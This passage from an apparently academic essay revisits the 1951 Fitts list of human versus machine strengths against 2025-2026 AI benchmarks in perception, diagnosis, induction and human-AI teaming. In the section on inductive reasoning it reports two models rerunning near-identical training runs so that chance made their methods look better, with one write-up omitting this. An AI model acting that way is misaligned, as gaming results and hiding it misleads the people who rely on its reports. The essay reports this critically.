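Johnson and colleagues argue that a scale of levels leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. In their example, a machine selects an action and carries it out once a human approves. The human depends on the machine for its reasons and some indication of how confident it is, while the machine depends on the human for preferences and constraints. Good teams also exchange help that the task does not strictly require, such as a warning or a message that someone is running late. The level number does not describe any of this. In the landing example, two computers could both work at level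 6 even if only one of them asked the controller whether any aircraft was short of fuel.

They also doubt that a higher level always gives the machine more power. A computer that only finds options can still make much of the choice, for example by showing the controller only three of the six landing orders when the controller has no other way to see the rest. This makes it hard to treat the levels as a measure of human control. Johnson and colleagues also think that the scale encourages the substitution assumption that Dekker and Woods attacked.

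One reply is that critics expect too much of the scale. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan later explained he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". The designer of a landing system still has to decide whether clearances go out before or after the controller agrees, and the scale describes that choice clearly. The designer can then work out what the controller and the system need from each other, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. This answers the objection if the levels only describe a decision, but many researchers have also used them to predict how well people will perform.

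In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) wants to improve those predictions with more detailed accounts of how people respond at each level. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also defends the approach and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of his model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of eighteen experiments, in which Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation improves routine performance but makes it harder for people to take over. Only four of the eighteen experiments had used participants other than students. To these four, Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. More automation was associated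 with better routine performance in one of the five studies and worse performance in another, and the other three showed no relationship.

Five studies are too few to show that the level makes no difference in skilled work, especially since each compared only a handful of conditions. But given their results, designers have little reason to rely on predictions from student experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration on cockpit automation. Several airlines had started with a simple hierarchy of levels and dropped it after gaining experience, because pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines had applied to a whole flight deck the kind of ranking that Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up for a single decision.

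## Which of the eleven statements still hold?

Four of the five machine advantages still hold, but none of the six human advantages holds without qualification. Ordinary machines surpassed people in some of these abilities long ago. The more recent changes come mostly from large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and often pictures, to answer questions and carry out instructions. In the table, the verdicts on faint signals, memory, deduction and simultaneous work are based mainly on what familiar equipment can do. The other verdicts draw on tests from 2025 and 2026.

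| Better in 1951 | Ability | Evidence now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Detecting faint light or sound | Electronic detectors can register single photons | Reversed |
| | Perceiving patterns | Models read many pictures correctly, but none of six could count tangled loops | Depends on the task |
| | Improvising | An AI system adapted its questions to each medical case and beat doctors, but no model met one employer's standard for office work | Depends on the task |
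| | Long-term storage and recall | Computers store and search whole libraries | Reversed |
| | Inductive reasoning | One model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, but others could not invent a method as good as a human one | Depends on the task |
| | Judgement | AI did better than doctors at diagnosis and worse than researchers at judging proposals | Depends on the task |
| Machines | Speed and force together | A robot arm's controller runs 200 times a second | Holds |
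| | Repetitive, routine tasks | Programmed machines repeat themselves reliably, but language models sometimes fail easy questions | Depends on the machine |
| | Brief storage, full erasure | Computers clear their working memory completely | Holds |
| | Deductive reasoning | Computers calculate and check long proofs | Holds |
| | Many things at once | One computer can run thousands of processes | Holds |

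In *Reflections on the 1951 Fitts list*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) surveyed people on whether they believed machines now surpassed humans. The survey recorded opinions from before large language models existed, and such opinions cannot establish how well machines perform.

### Machines that do not repeat themselves

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues compared people with machines that followed built-in rules and did the same thing every time unless a part failed. In the foreword to the report that Fitts edited, Viteles quoted a reviewer, T. Gordon, who warned that human output, unlike a machine's, "is not always simply a function of input". The built-in rules explain much of both columns of the list, because they made machines dependable at routine work and computation but unable to improvise.

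The developers of a language model, however, do not write a rule for each task, and the model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency on questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Some tested simple arithmetic or following a formatting instruction, while others were about pictures, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the variants of a question, the five averaged 85.8%, and one of the other models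 scored 18.6%.

So the best models could answer the questions, but not every time. They are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than on this test, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Still, small error rates matter in routine work. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 74% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake.

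A language model can gain abilities from the human column without having the consistency listed in the machine column, so "machine" no longer names one set of abilities. Machines also differ in how well they can erase information. A computer can erase a flight plan completely, but a developer cannot simply delete one fact that a language model learned in training.

A designer now has to ask both whether a machine should do a job and which machine should do it. In the landing example, an ordinary program can calculate the delays for all six orders and get the same answers each time. A language model might be more useful for recognizing that a pilot's radio message means the aircraft is short of fuel, a situation the program's designer may not have provided for.

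### Perception

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers in the Google test. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

Other tests found larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems of 17 kinds, many of which involved scanning a whole picture and keeping count. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine problems, or 10.6%. The people solved all five problems that involved counting the loops in a tangle, and none of the models solved any. The human average is rough because only three people took part, but it would have to be very far off to change the result. The models date from around the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses when it appeared in November, using 2,876 questions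 about things that people see easily.

People do poorly on some visual tasks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people averaged 70.0% over thirteen tasks and the strongest model averaged 51.5%. Repeating the single best answer for each task, without looking at the pictures, would have scored 36.7%. On one task people scored 93.3% and no model exceeded 7.2%, but on another people scored only 23.3%.

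The pictorial displays that the 1951 report recommended for controllers would work poorly for a language model. A designer could avoid much of the problem by sending the model each aircraft's position and altitude as numbers. Whether the list is still right about perception therefore depends partly on the form in which the machine receives its information.

### Judgement and improvisation

Medical diagnosis is a reasonable test of judgement in the 1951 report's sense, since a doctor compares a patient with others he has treated or read about.

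Microsoft researchers built such a test, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. One program supplies the results from the full case record, or makes up realistic ones if the record has none. Another scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

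Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

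This reverses the 1951 statement for one kind of judgement. However, the physicians worked alone, and a hospital would send many of the difficult cases to a team of specialists. The cases were also simulated, so the scores do not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

AI did worse in a test with no known correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked language models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements about the proposals, and the test kept only the judgements they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

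The scoring favours people, since a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. This is hard to avoid because, unlike a diagnosis, a research proposal that nobody funds is never shown to be right or wrong. In such cases "better judgement" may mean little more than agreement with experts, which makes humans and machines harder to compare.

Improvisation raises similar problems. MAI-DxO changes its questions as evidence arrives, which Fitts and his colleagues would probably have called a flexible procedure. But office work is less structured than a diagnosis. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The two models named in the title were the strongest of the six on the group's general index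 of ability, so a high overall score did not guarantee acceptable work. One employer's tasks cannot represent all flexible work, but the result gives some reason to think that people keep an advantage in it.

### Inductive reasoning

Machines can now reason inductively, but it is unclear whether people still do it better, because two tests published in October 2026 support different answers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and people choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each of eight tasks posed a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant described an experiment in words, and a separate AI program, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. This repeated until the participant had used 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn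 recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that human baseline, which means, roughly, that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks, one of which the model refused to do. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, had doubled every 14.6 months. The recent gain is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

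*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. It then compared their inventions with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

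Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research done by such a model, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn gave participants a fixed problem, quick feedback and a separate program to do the coding. Their best model was also not one of the two that Epoch AI tested. The Epoch models had to both think of a method and make it work. Newer models that already knew the human method still could not fully match it, so some of the failure came from difficulty carrying out ideas rather than a lack of them.

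Choosing the next experiment is a modest form of induction, and at least one model now does it more efficiently than good human researchers. Epoch AI's task is closer to the 1951 report's example of Einstein's original idea, and people did better at it.

### Does knowing who is better divide the work?

A designer who knows which statements still hold also needs to know whether following them leads to a good division of work. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested this with people and a robot sharing one tool. The task simulated polishing damage off a surface, with black rectangles on a horizontal screen representing the damage. A robot arm held a rotary tool with handlebars, which had to move over the damage and press down. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to 40 newtons, about the weight of four kilograms. Pressing anywhere else caused new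 damage, which the researchers called overblending.

Twenty-six participants tried four allocations, with five trials of each:

- The participant moved the tool and pressed.
- The participant moved the tool and the robot pressed.
- The robot moved the tool and the participant pressed.
- The robot did both, and the participant pressed a button to correct it when it strayed.

Mol and colleagues took the list to mean that people should decide where to work and machines should apply steady force, so they expected the second allocation to work better than the third. As expected, participants caused significantly less overblending when they moved the tool and the robot pressed than they did under the third allocation. They also found the work less physically demanding and less frustrating, and felt more engaged. Supervising the robot ranked second of the four allocations in overall acceptance.

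This supports the list, but only on a particular reading. The list also includes quick, precise control among machines' strengths, which a designer could use to justify letting the robot move the tool. When the robot moved the tool in the experiment, it followed a set path at a set speed, and a more adaptable robot might have done better. The researchers made the supervised robot stray at fixed points to keep participants engaged. A real supervisor might wait weeks for a fault, and then the problems of boredom and sudden takeover would return.

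The participants also felt much less autonomy when the robot moved the tool than when it did the pressing. Speed and accuracy scores would not have shown this.

Evidence on decisions is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) examined when people and AI do better together than either does alone. It covered 106 experiments and 370 measured effects from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract of the published version, reprinted by The Living Library. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative tasks. Almost all of this research predates today's language models, so it is best read as historical evidence, but it shows that adding the weaker performer to a decision may make the result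 worse.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a partial explanation. People who get no chance to learn from working with an AI system cannot adapt how they use it, so a short experiment may underestimate what an experienced team could do.

A later test, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), compared ways of checking whether published findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but they had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors. AI working by itself reproduced 37% of the results, which the researchers consider a lower bound on what AI can do. They suggest that it could still be useful where nobody has the time or money to check papers at all. The right division of work there depends on what would happen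 without the machine, rather than on whether humans or machines are better at the task.

### Air traffic control

Fitts and his co-authors expected people to have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come". The decision tools that Sheridan described in 2014 still left a person to choose or approve each action, so the forecast held for at least six decades.

The forecast did not depend on every statement in the list staying true. A machine may now recall more than a controller and diagnose an unusual problem well, but still be unsuitable for issuing clearances if it occasionally makes an elementary mistake. A designer who let a language model propose clearances could have a simpler machine that follows fixed rules check them, as the 1951 report proposed for catching human lapses.
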